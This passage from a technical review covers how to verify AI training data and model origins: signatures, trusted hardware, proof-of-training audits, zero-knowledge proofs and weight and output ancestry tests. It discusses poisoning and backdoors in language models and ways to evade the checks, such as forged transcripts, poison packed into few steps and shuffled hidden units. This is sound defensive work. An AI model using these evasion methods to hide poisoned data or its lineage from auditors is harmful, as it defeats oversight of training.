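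If an intruder changes a label from "truck" to "car" after signing, the root no longer matches and training stops. But if an annotator entered that false label before signing, the program includes it when building the tree, so the root matches and training goes ahead. Dahme didn't test the second case, but the result follows from the design.

Dahme also wants every earlier stage to sign its output, starting with the annotations. Those signatures would reveal whether anyone altered the labels on their way from the annotation company to the developer, but not whether the annotation company flipped the labels itself, because it would then sign the flipped version. Dahme counts a compromised annotation company among the possible attackers, yet the paper's table of defences lists signatures, without qualification, as a way to catch flipped labels.

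The same table contains a much simpler defence, measuring accuracy separately for each type of vehicle. This would reveal the attack regardless of who flipped the labels or when, if the test labels are correct. It works here because the attack ruins accuracy across a whole category, but it wouldn't find a backdoor that needs a secret trigger.

### What trusted hardware measures and signs

So far, readers have had to trust whoever runs the pipeline. An operator with full control of the machines could train on one dataset and sign a statement about another. AIBoMGen's users also have to trust the platform's operator. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it ran, even to people who don't trust the machine's owner.

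*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Intel's TDX technology, which protects an entire virtual machine (a software-defined computer running inside a physical one). When the virtual machine starts, Intel's firmware hashes the software in it. That software then hashes the dataset, the settings and the model's architecture, trains the model, and hashes the finished weights.

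The hashes go into a report, along with a challenge value from whoever requested the proof, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The processor protects the report with a secret key that software can't read. Another Intel component then checks and signs it. If a graphics processor (GPU) did some of the work, the report also includes signed evidence that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip with the expected configuration.

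A verifier checks Intel's signature on the report and compares the software's hash with the hash of a program they have reviewed. They can then compare the dataset's hash with the one they expected. Because the report also contains the hash of the weights, the developer can't attach the report to a different model.

PAL\*M builds on *Laminator*, an earlier system by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024). Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel built Atlas to link attestations from many stages. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues describe the newest system, EVOLVE, in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (November 2026).

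| System | What it covers | Measured overhead | Largest workload tested | What a verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laminator | Dataset statistics, training, test scores and single outputs, without a GPU | At most 0.32% for training, but 40–3,955% for a single output | Training an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters | Intel, and outside certifiers for the data's origin |
| Atlas | Each stage from data preparation to deployment, without GPU attestation | Under 8% for training | Fine-tuning search-ranking models built on 2-billion-parameter models | The hardware, the log's operator, the verification service and key management |
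| PAL\*M | Data preparation, training, fine-tuning, testing and chats, with a GPU | 5.6% for training, up to 2.3% for fine-tuning, up to 42.5% for data processing | Pretraining a 124-million-parameter model and fine-tuning one with 8 billion | Intel and NVIDIA |
| EVOLVE | Which code produced a model's output, without a GPU | Average time per request 1.07 times the baseline for decision trees and 2.13 times for small neural networks | Running a 29-megabyte set of decision trees | The processor, its firmware and the tools that compiled the monitor |

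Atlas comes closest to the six steps above. Each attestation includes the hash of every input's attestation, forming a chain from the finished model back to its data. A modified version of Sigstore's log stores the chain, and a verification service checks each input before the next stage uses it. Spoczynski and colleagues believe this would reveal undeclared datasets. It would if the data entered at a stage that Atlas monitors, but a producer could mix in another source beforehand and hand over the result as one file.

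PAL\*M handles a problem that came up with data version control, which is that training programs read data in random order from a disk that somebody could tamper with. It hashes each record as the program reads it, together with the record's position in the dataset. It then multiplies the hashes together, with *n* as the number of times the program read each record and *p* as a large prime number:

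H = h(record 1)^n₁ × h(record 2)^n₂ × … (mod p)

The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so a verifier gets the same H however the program shuffled the data. H also depends on how often the program read each record, so a different training mixture gives a different H.

This takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record, which matters little when training on a record takes much longer, but matters more for simple data processing. The paper reports 42.5% overhead for calculating statistics on the BookCorpus dataset, but that is a share of the total time, which understates the slowdown. The calculation took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. A developer only has to do this once per dataset, though, and it adds almost no time if the whole dataset fits in protected memory.

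The baseline runs also took place inside a protected virtual machine, so PAL\*M's figures exclude the overhead of the protection itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite another study that measured this overhead at under 10% for models such as Llama 2.

Hashing would be fast enough for developers to use PAL\*M with large models. The 260 billion tokens in Souly and colleagues' largest run would make about 254 million records of 1,024 tokens. One processor core could hash them in about a week, and many cores could share the work. Scaling PAL\*M to many GPUs would be harder, since its tests used only one and developers train large models on thousands. The PAL\*M team thinks each machine could attest to its share of the data, but leaves open how to verify all the reports and deal with compromised machines. Zero-knowledge proofs of training don't need special hardware, but they are far slower.

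Laminator, Atlas and PAL\*M identify the software that was present when the protected environment started. If an attacker later exploits a bug in that software, they could replace the weights after the program has hashed them, and the report would look normal. EVOLVE addresses this weakness by monitoring the program's memory writes and certain function calls, and recording whether any code other than the requested operation tried to write the output. It can't monitor GPU writes, and the team tested it only on running models, so it doesn't yet help anyone verify training.

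None of these systems can detect whether the data was poisoned before it arrived. They also exclude some attacks on the hardware. For example, PAL\*M's security analysis leaves out physical attacks, such as tapping the connection to the memory chips. That is reasonable when a developer rents machines from a cloud company and wants protection from its staff, but less so when the developer owns the data centre and is the party the verifier doesn't trust.

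### When the signer is dishonest or somebody steals the key

A dishonest signer, or a thief with the signer's key, can put a valid signature on poisoned data. CoSAI recommends short-lived certificates partly because of this risk and cites the SolarWinds attack as a case of leaked keys. But in that attack, hackers broke into the system where SolarWinds built its widely used network software and put malicious code into the updates. The company then signed the updates with its own key, so a short-lived certificate would have made no difference.

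Keys can be stolen even from trusted hardware. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who extract a processor's attestation key can forge its reports, and they cite a 2018 attack that extracted such keys from Intel chips.

Defenders of signatures reply that signatures narrow down who could have tampered with the data. Without them, Dahme's 48 flipped labels could be the work of anyone who had write access to the label files before training. If the annotation company signed the labels on delivery and the labels still match the signature, investigators can concentrate on the company and on anyone who could sign in its name. If each annotator signed their own batch, investigators could also see whether all 48 came from the same person.

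How much a signature narrows the list of suspects depends on what it identifies. Many attestations name an automated pipeline, so everyone who can change the pipeline's code remains a suspect. Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign at any time and from anywhere. Sigstore requires an attacker to control an account or pipeline at the time of signing, and the log entry gives investigators a date to start from.

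CoSAI argues that attackers who want to hide their involvement would have to compromise several parties, including the system that creates the model and the one that issues certificates. This applies to an outsider forging the whole record, but an intruder inside the pipeline only needs to change the data before the pipeline signs it, as the SolarWinds hackers did with code.

The reply is strongest for labels, fine-tuning datasets and a company's internal processing, where a known person or organisation handles the data at each stage. Signed records also have some deterrent value there, since an annotation company could lose its customers if bad data were traced to it. Somebody who uploads a poisoned dataset from a new account has little to lose and can open another account the next day.

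Signatures are much less useful for tracing who wrote text from the web. The person who posts a comment doesn't sign it, so the first signature comes from the operator of the crawler that saved the page. That signature can help show that the people who handled the text afterwards didn't change it, but the original author could still be almost anyone.

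## Checking a developer's account of its training run

A developer can sign a false account of its own training run. Trusted hardware would make this harder, but it isn't yet ready for large runs. An auditor can instead test the account directly. The developer hands over a training transcript, which consists of the data, data order, code, settings and checkpoints that it says produced the final weights. The auditor then checks whether training on that data leads to those weights.

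A transcript can be false because it lists data that was never used, such as data for safety training the developer skipped, or because it omits data that was used. Omissions matter more for poisoning and are much harder to detect.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that checked developers' accounts by repeating their whole training runs would need as much computing power as all the developers it audited combined. Repeating a run also wouldn't produce exactly the same weights, because GPUs introduce small random differences that build up over a long run.

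### Proof-of-learning and forged transcripts

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a check that needs less computation, to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The owner saves checkpoints during training. An auditor picks a few of them, repeats the training from each to the checkpoint that follows it, and checks that the results are close to the owner's. A thief who copied only the finished weights wouldn't have the earlier checkpoints.

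Other researchers later showed that people could forge transcripts. For example, a forger can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished ones, or design training examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. One team forged transcripts that supported false claims about the training data of small networks.

Proof-of-learning was only meant to stop forgers who used less computation than the original training run. A developer who wants to hide some of its data may be willing to use more, and it already has a full set of real checkpoints to work from.

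### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. Suppose a developer trains on dataset D\* and gets the weights W\*. A valid protocol has to meet two conditions:

- If the developer truthfully reports D\*, the auditor accepts with high probability.
- If the developer reports any other dataset, the auditor rejects it with high probability, however much computing power the developer can feasibly spend on the forgery.

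"High probability" here means well above one half. That is enough to deter a developer that lies only when it expects not to be caught.

Choi and colleagues offer practical tests but don't claim to have met this definition. They accept that any feasible audit will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples.

#### A seed that depends on the data

The developer first has to give up control over the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a random seed, *s*, which the developer calculates from the dataset:

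s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

H is a cryptographic hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, and ∘ means joining strings end to end. The developer chooses s_rand, a 32-bit number, so it can run several experiments on the same data. A public random number generator turns *s* into the starting weights and the data order. An auditor who has the dataset, or just the hash of each example, can recalculate *s* and check that the first checkpoint matches.

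Making the seed depend on the training data stops a forger from designing examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. To design such an example, the forger has to know the weights at the moment the model trains on it. But changing even one bit of the example changes the seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the whole dataset.

The forger could still try many seeds to look for convenient starting weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take far too long for a large neural network. The argument fails for simple linear models, which end up with nearly the same weights whatever weights they start from.

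#### The memorisation test

A language model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. Choi and colleagues measure this with the loss, which is high when a model predicts a text badly. For an example *d* and weights *W*, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

The held-out examples are the last ones in the random order. The developer leaves them out of training and can't choose which ones they are.

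Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.20 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one training example falls from 3.19 to 3.05. Memorisation of that example, measured as the gap between the two losses, rises from 0.01 to 0.15, which suggests that the model trained on it between the checkpoints. One example is weak evidence, so the auditor tests about 1% of the examples in each segment (the training between two neighbouring checkpoints).

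The auditor can also estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. The auditor sets a threshold so that 10% of held-out examples have smaller jumps in memorisation. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, about 10% of its examples would also fall below the threshold. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, of the segment.

#### Retraining selected segments

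For a stronger test, the auditor loads one checkpoint, trains on the data listed for the next segment, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint:

error = ‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the developer's checkpoints before and after the segment, and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result from rerunning the segment. The formula divides the distance between Wᵢ and Ŵᵢ by the average distance that training moved the weights. The auditor sets the limit for this error just above the differences that GPUs cause between honest reruns.

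Retraining takes a lot of compute, so the auditor retrains only the segments that look suspicious, plus a few chosen at random. A segment looks suspicious if it fails the memorisation test, the weights moved unusually far, or the held-out loss jumped.

### Which false reports the tests caught

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They trained it for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. They also tested published checkpoints of three Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, had released the exact order of their training data.

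In both families, memorisation was highest at the checkpoint immediately after the model had trained on the data, and then faded. The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging for auditing them. It was weaker near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less.

The team then simulated four kinds of false report:

| False report | What the simulated developer did | What gave it away |
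|---|---|---|
| Joined runs | Switched to a different run after the ninth checkpoint, to hide that run's earlier data | The weights jumped, and the model had no memory of the earlier segments |
| Invented checkpoints | Filled the gap between two real checkpoints with mixtures of them | The memorisation peaks were missing |
| Skipped data | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | The memorisation test |
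| Added data | Secretly added 50% more web text, or 5% of computer code, to one segment | The weights moved unusually far, and retraining gave a different result |

The memorisation test did not detect unlisted data that the developer had added, because an auditor can only test examples it knows about. The test is good at showing that a developer used the data it listed, but an auditor looking for unlisted data has to rely on changes in the weights and on retraining.

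The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. For each segment, the auditor calculates losses for four samples, each 1% the size of the segment. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same example, so the total is 4 × 1% ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3%. This doesn't include retraining, which adds 5.6% for each of the 18 segments.

### How many segments to retrain

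Suppose the auditor retrains three of the 18 segments, chosen at random, and that retraining always exposes an altered segment. If the developer altered one segment, the chance of finding it is 3/18, or 1/6. If it altered nine, the auditor misses them only when all three choices come from the nine honest segments:

1 − (9/18 × 8/17 × 7/16) ≈ 0.90

| Altered segments | Chance that the auditor finds at least one |
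|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 6 | 73% |
| 9 | 90% |

The chance of finding a single altered segment equals the share of the run that the auditor retrains, so 90% confidence requires repeating 90% of the training. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computing needed for each check but doesn't improve the odds for the same total amount of computing. Random retraining is therefore useful mainly against a developer who cheats throughout the run.

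Several auditors can share the work. In *SEDULity* (2025), a proposal for rewarding useful computation on a blockchain, each member of a group chooses which stages to repeat. If three auditors each independently chose three of the 18 segments to retrain, their chance of finding a single altered segment would rise to 42%, but they would do three times the work in total.

### What the tests miss

Choi and colleagues state that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of a segment, or about 25 million tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents contained about one-sixtieth as much text. If an addition changes the weights less than ordinary GPU noise does, it passes the retraining test even when the auditor picks the right segment.

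A developer could also edit the weights directly, as long as the change is small. Or it could temporarily use a lower learning rate than it reported, so that training on extra data doesn't move the weights suspiciously far. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether a developer could do this without damaging the model.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task, is a larger gap. The developer can't calculate the seed from the whole dataset before training, because the model produces the data during training. Developers now rely heavily on this kind of training, so even a flawless audit of pretraining would cover only part of a leading model's training.

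The auditor also sees the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so that only hashes leave the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar plan, in which devices attached to the network cables would record evidence during training and inspectors would check random samples of it on isolated machines.

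Finally, the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the run, and few organisations have enough for the largest runs. One idea is to have the developer retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. The auditor then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and the two sides repeat this until a segment is short enough for the auditor to check on its own hardware.

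### Checking random steps during training

A more recent system does much better on unlisted data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that runs alongside training and writes a signed record of every step. Each entry contains a hash of the data batch and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state (the running averages that guide each update) before and after the step. The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next. The program also repeats a random 1% of steps and checks the results.

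Someone who later reads the record doesn't need to repeat any training and can also ask whether a particular example was in the training data. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, which used two GPUs, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

In a comparison, the new method and Choi and colleagues' statistical test both detected missing data, but only the new method reliably detected added data. Liu and Sharma report that it detects with near certainty any amount of data large enough for a poisoning attack.

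The chance of repeating a poisoned training step depends on how the attacker spreads the data. The experiments scattered it evenly through training. If 250 poisoned documents each fall in a different step and the program repeats 1% of steps, the chance that it repeats at least one poisoned step is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the attacker packs the documents into ten steps, the chance drops to about 10%. Liu and Sharma didn't test this. Packing the documents might also weaken the attack, if Souly and colleagues are right that the number of poisoned steps matters.

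The bigger weakness is that the program runs on the developer's own machines. Its designers scrambled its code to make it hard to understand or alter, and they assume the developer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption seems reasonable for the system's intended use, a public leaderboard of academic models. But a large company with a strong reason to cheat could assign a team of engineers to reverse-engineer the program.

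An honest developer could also use the record to check whether an employee or intruder fed extra data into a run. Such a developer has no reason to attack the program and doesn't have to show its data to anyone.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the statement is that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. Committing to a dataset means publishing a fingerprint, such as a Merkle root, that fixes its contents but keeps them secret. The process usually looks like this:

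1. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the training settings.
2. It trains the model and expresses each training step as a large set of equations.
3. For each step, it produces a proof that it knows data and intermediate results that satisfy the equations and match the commitments.
4. It combines these into one short proof.
5. The auditor checks the short proof, often in less than a second.

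Checking a calculation can be much faster than doing it. Training mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables, A and B, with 4,096 rows and columns each takes about 69 billion multiplications. To check a claimed answer, C, an auditor can pick a random list of 4,096 numbers, r, and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. This takes about 50 million multiplications, and a wrong answer almost never passes if the numbers in r are drawn from a large enough range. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea that also work when the auditor can't see the tables.

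Producing the proof is the slow part. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that most proof systems need exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips are built for fast approximate arithmetic. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. The software allocated about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one step of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, and could run on one GPU only because it handled one layer at a time.

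#### How large the proofs have become

Early systems could handle only tiny models. In 2023, Garg and colleagues proved the training of a simple statistical model (a logistic regression with about 1,000 parameters). Kaizen and ZKAudit, both from 2024, proved individual training steps for small image models.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) handles models of up to 13 billion parameters by limiting the developer to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small tables added to them. The system, since renamed VeriLoRA, proves that each update to those tables is correct. According to Xia and colleagues, each training step takes between two and four minutes to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the slower speed, one GPU would need 29 days to prove a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps.

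*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that covers a whole LoRA run and is linked to provenance records. The dataset's Merkle tree includes each example's source, licence and preprocessing. The proof shows that every batch came from the committed dataset and that the developer followed the declared settings. It can also show that the developer kept to a limit, such as medical texts making up no more than 5% of the data. When the team changed the learning rate without declaring it, the proof failed.

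Each step took 16.8 or 31.2 seconds to prove, depending on the size of the added tables. The final proof was about 4 to 6 megabytes and took less than 200 milliseconds to check. The arithmetic in the proof system made the model slightly worse, raising its perplexity by 2–3%.

These times are hard to interpret because Akgül and colleagues don't report the size of the model, which largely determines how long a proof takes. They also give figures for an epoch (one pass through the data) of 10,000 steps, although 200,000 examples in batches of 64 make only 3,125. The design is promising, but somebody should repeat the measurements on a named model before anyone relies on them.

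*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reached 13 billion parameters, but with a different kind of proof, in which the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in the paper's title, the proof doesn't cover the training data. The reported times are sums of separately measured operations on artificial inputs, so they don't show how long a complete proof would take.

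| System | What the developer proves | Largest model | Time to produce the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | It trained the model on the committed data | About 1,000 parameters | 10 minutes, plus an hour for the commitment | 350 MB |
| Kaizen | It carried out a training step correctly | 10.1 million | 15 minutes per step | 1.6 MB |
| ZKAudit | It carried out a training step correctly | 3.5 million | 5.5 minutes per step | 9 kB |
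| Liao and colleagues | It carried out a LoRA step correctly | 13 billion | About 4 minutes per step | – |
| Akgül and colleagues | A whole LoRA run used only committed data and declared settings | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model gets a certain loss on the auditor's text | 13 billion | About 2 minutes, plus a one-off commitment | 17–20 MiB for models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters |

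Researchers have also written proofs for models that aren't neural networks. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) covers XGBoost, the decision-tree program that Radanliev and colleagues used to predict cancer outcomes. A hospital or bank that trains small models on sensitive tabular data may be able to use such proofs long before a language-model developer can.

#### What a proof says about poisoned data

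A complete proof of training would rule out even a single unlisted document, which none of the retraining methods can do. But a proof, like a signature, would still be valid if somebody had poisoned the data beforehand. A proof of LoRA fine-tuning also doesn't cover the original model, so it can't reveal a backdoor from pretraining.

If a developer keeps its training data secret and gives an auditor only a proof, the auditor can't search the data for poisoned documents. ZKAudit partly solves this problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the developer first commits to its data and weights, and auditors can later ask it to prove the answers to other questions about them. Once somebody has identified a poisoned document, an auditor could in principle ask for proof of whether the dataset contains it.

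### What an auditor could establish about a frontier run

The largest training runs involve hundreds of billions of parameters and cost around $100 million or more. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate that existing zero-knowledge methods would multiply that cost by about 500,000, to about $50 trillion.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, published in June 2026, proposes a way to check a developer's account of its training run. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. Devices on the network cables would independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor would pick steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that a sample of the numbers is correct.

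They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs would have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order to give identical results each time. They think a working prototype is about three years away. It wouldn't initially cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and are now common among leading developers.

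The title overstates the evidence, since nobody has built the system and its inventors list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving that the backward pass, the part of a training step that works out how to change each weight, was computed correctly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues write that nobody has done this for a model with even a million parameters. Kaizen did it for a model with ten million, so they presumably mean that nobody has done it with the approximate arithmetic that GPUs use. Since the auditor checks only some steps, a developer who cheats in very few steps could still escape detection.

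For now, an auditor of a frontier run would have to choose from these options:

| Method | What it could support today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation test | The developer used most of the pretraining data it listed, in roughly the order it gave | Choi and colleagues' main experiments stopped at 1 billion parameters |
| Segment retraining | The developer added no large amount of unlisted data in the segments that the auditor repeated | The auditor needs similar hardware and access to confidential data |
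| Signed record with random replay | Nothing yet at this scale. For a 2-billion-parameter model, it could make unlisted data in 300 or more steps unlikely to escape | The developer controls the machine that runs the checking program |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Nothing about pretraining. It could cover a short LoRA run on a model with up to 13 billion parameters | Producing the proof takes too long |
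| Zero-knowledge proof of a test score | Nothing yet at this scale. It could cover the loss of a 13-billion-parameter model on chosen text | It doesn't cover the training data |

None of these methods could show that a frontier developer used no unlisted data, which is the most important claim to check when a backdoor needs only 250 documents. Spending more on retraining wouldn't help much. An auditor with a budget of $1 million could repeat about 1% of a $100 million run. If the developer had altered one segment, the auditor would have about a 1% chance of picking it.

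The memorisation test and segment retraining are still worth using, because they would expose a developer that invented a large part of its dataset or trained heavily on something it had promised to leave out. But the developer has to prepare for them by calculating the seed before training starts, recording the data order and keeping the checkpoints. If it finishes training without doing so, the auditor cannot rule out a forged transcript.

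## Testing a model's origins without the developer's help

Outsiders can test a released model even if its developer kept no training transcript or won't share one, because anyone can download the weights of an open model or send prompts to most closed ones. They can investigate whether the developer built the model from an earlier one and whether it trained the model on a particular dataset. Tests of ancestry work well unless somebody has tried to hide it, but tests of training data are much weaker, and researchers disagree about whether most of them can prove anything.

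A model's ancestry is worth testing because many developers don't record it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) counts 2.9 million model pages on Hugging Face and cites an earlier finding that over 60% of the site's models name no parent. Hugging Face doesn't verify the parents that developers name.

### Comparing weights

Before training a model from scratch, a developer sets its weights to random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they are trained on the same data. Fine-tuning usually changes a finished model's weights only slightly, so the new model's weights remain similar to the original's.

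Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. It uses a layer's hidden units, each of which computes one intermediate number. Their order means nothing. If somebody swaps units 3 and 7 along with their connections, the model behaves exactly as before, and ordinary training is equally likely to produce either order. The test has three steps:

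1. In each layer, pair off the units of models A and B so that the weights of each pair are as similar as possible.
2. Measure how closely the positions of the paired units agree, using a rank correlation.
3. Combine the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement between unrelated models.

If a developer fine-tuned model B from model A, each unit in A pairs with the same-numbered unit in B. If the models are unrelated, the pairing is random. With ten units, all ten would line up by chance once in 3.6 million tries, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has thousands of units in each of its 32 layers. A tester who requires a p-value below one in a million will wrongly link about one in a million unrelated pairs of models. This error rate holds whatever data the developers used, as long as at least one of them trained their model in the ordinary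 way.

The team compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B and got negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. Long fine-tuning didn't hide the link, as with Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers started from Llama 2 and trained it on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2 70B.

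A developer can defeat this test by shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's quality. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Each unit in these models has two sets of incoming weights, and any shuffle has to move both sets together. The second test matches units between the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores on the 141 pairs of unrelated models were spread out as p-values should be. It still worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch, and it also works on pruned models, which have had some of their weights removed. The team used it to identify the layers that Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when it made Llama 3.2 3B.

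Neither test can distinguish a parent model from a sibling, so two separate fine-tunes of Llama 2 look related in the same way as Llama 2 and its fine-tune. The tests also don't cover distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs. If the new model started from its own random weights, the two share no weights, and Zhu and colleagues count them as independent.

Bin Adil and Aamir have built a scanner that applies several published weight tests to models on Hugging Face. It reads 100–300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and takes about two minutes. In a benchmark with 13 known descendants and 107 unrelated pairs, it found every parent and made no false matches. But a scanner with a false-positive rate of 2.8% would still have a 5% chance of making no errors on the 107 unrelated pairs. At that rate, comparing one model with all 37 base models in the scanner's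 database would produce about one false match. The benchmark is too small to justify a public accusation based on the scanner alone.

The scanner missed SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it can't yet align models of different depths. It does better with merged models, which are made by averaging the weights of several others. Monarch-7B's creator had published the shares of its three parents as 36%, 34% and 30%, and the scanner estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. However, Bin Adil and Aamir had to supply the right candidate parents. When they left out the true parent of another model, the scanner divided the shares among its grandparents. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer weight test but leaves merging, deliberate evasion and chance matches in large collections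 to future research.

### Comparing outputs

If a company offers a model only as an online service, testers have to work from its answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspect model and its possible parents the same random prompts and count how often each parent produces the same next token as the suspect. Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers also measure the suspect's agreement with control models, which have similar abilities but can't be its ancestors.

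Suppose the suspect agrees with its alleged parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts (50%) and with the closest control on 1,200 (40%). That gap is nearly eight times the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation, so luck can't plausibly explain it. A gap between 41% and 40% would be less than one standard deviation. The result counts as a match only if the suspect agrees with the alleged parent clearly more often than with any control.

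The team tried this on over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the declared matches were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the real ones. The team had set a 5% limit on false positives, but it covers only chance errors from the choice of prompts, not unrelated models that behave alike, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Using more prompts made a slightly larger share of the declared matches false, because the test began to pick up these weaker similarities.

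The choice of controls matters even more. If the controls include no coding models, for example, any two coding models may look related. With four randomly chosen controls, only 55% of matches were correct in a collection of general-purpose models, and under 10% in a more varied one. When the testers named one suspected parent in advance, almost every match was correct.

Heavy fine-tuning can prevent output tests from identifying a model's parent. Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of CodeLlama, a programming model built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models. Their test comparing the models' weights easily linked the two. Testers who have the weights should therefore use them. Output tests may still help detect distillation, though a match wouldn't show whether the developer had copied the weights or only imitated the answers.

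A model can have several ancestors, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for listing them. The method repeatedly looks for a candidate that is unusually similar to the model under test, adds it to the list, and stops when the remaining candidates look equally distant. In a test with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, it found both 96% of the time, and the average list had 2.1 names. Given enough prompts, a mathematical guarantee limits how often the list misses a true ancestor. Without further assumptions, the guarantee doesn't limit how many unrelated models the list includes, which matters more to anyone facing an accusation. The method also can't find an ancestor that isn't among the candidates.

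### Recovering the order of the training data

Language models retain recent training data slightly better than older data, an effect Choi and colleagues used to check a developer's checkpoints. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same effect to test from a model's outputs whether it was derived from another model. The test measures the correlation between when each example appeared in the alleged parent's training and the probability the suspect model assigns to it. Some sentences are easier to predict than others, so the test also subtracts an unrelated model's score for each example to reduce noise.

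The correlation was only between 0.001 and 0.1 in tests on unmodified models, so detecting it takes many examples. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is about one standard deviation from zero, which could easily happen by chance, but with a million examples it is about ten standard deviations from zero.

The team tested over 40 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all fine-tuned from Pythia or another open model family, OLMo. The p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, the fine-tuning that obscured the link had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

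The false-positive rate is exact because the parent's developer shuffled the data at random before training, so an unrelated model cannot reflect that order. But the tester needs to know the order, and usually only the parent's developer knows it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a secretive developer could let others run the test on part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles.

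Researchers also tried to identify a model from text it had written, without any access to the model. One version of this test needed several hundred thousand tokens. A second version needed only a few hundred, but the original model's developer would have to repeat the end of the training run several times with the data in a different order. Most of the evidence for the second version comes from toy models with 3 million parameters.

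### Pangu, Solar Open and Composer 2

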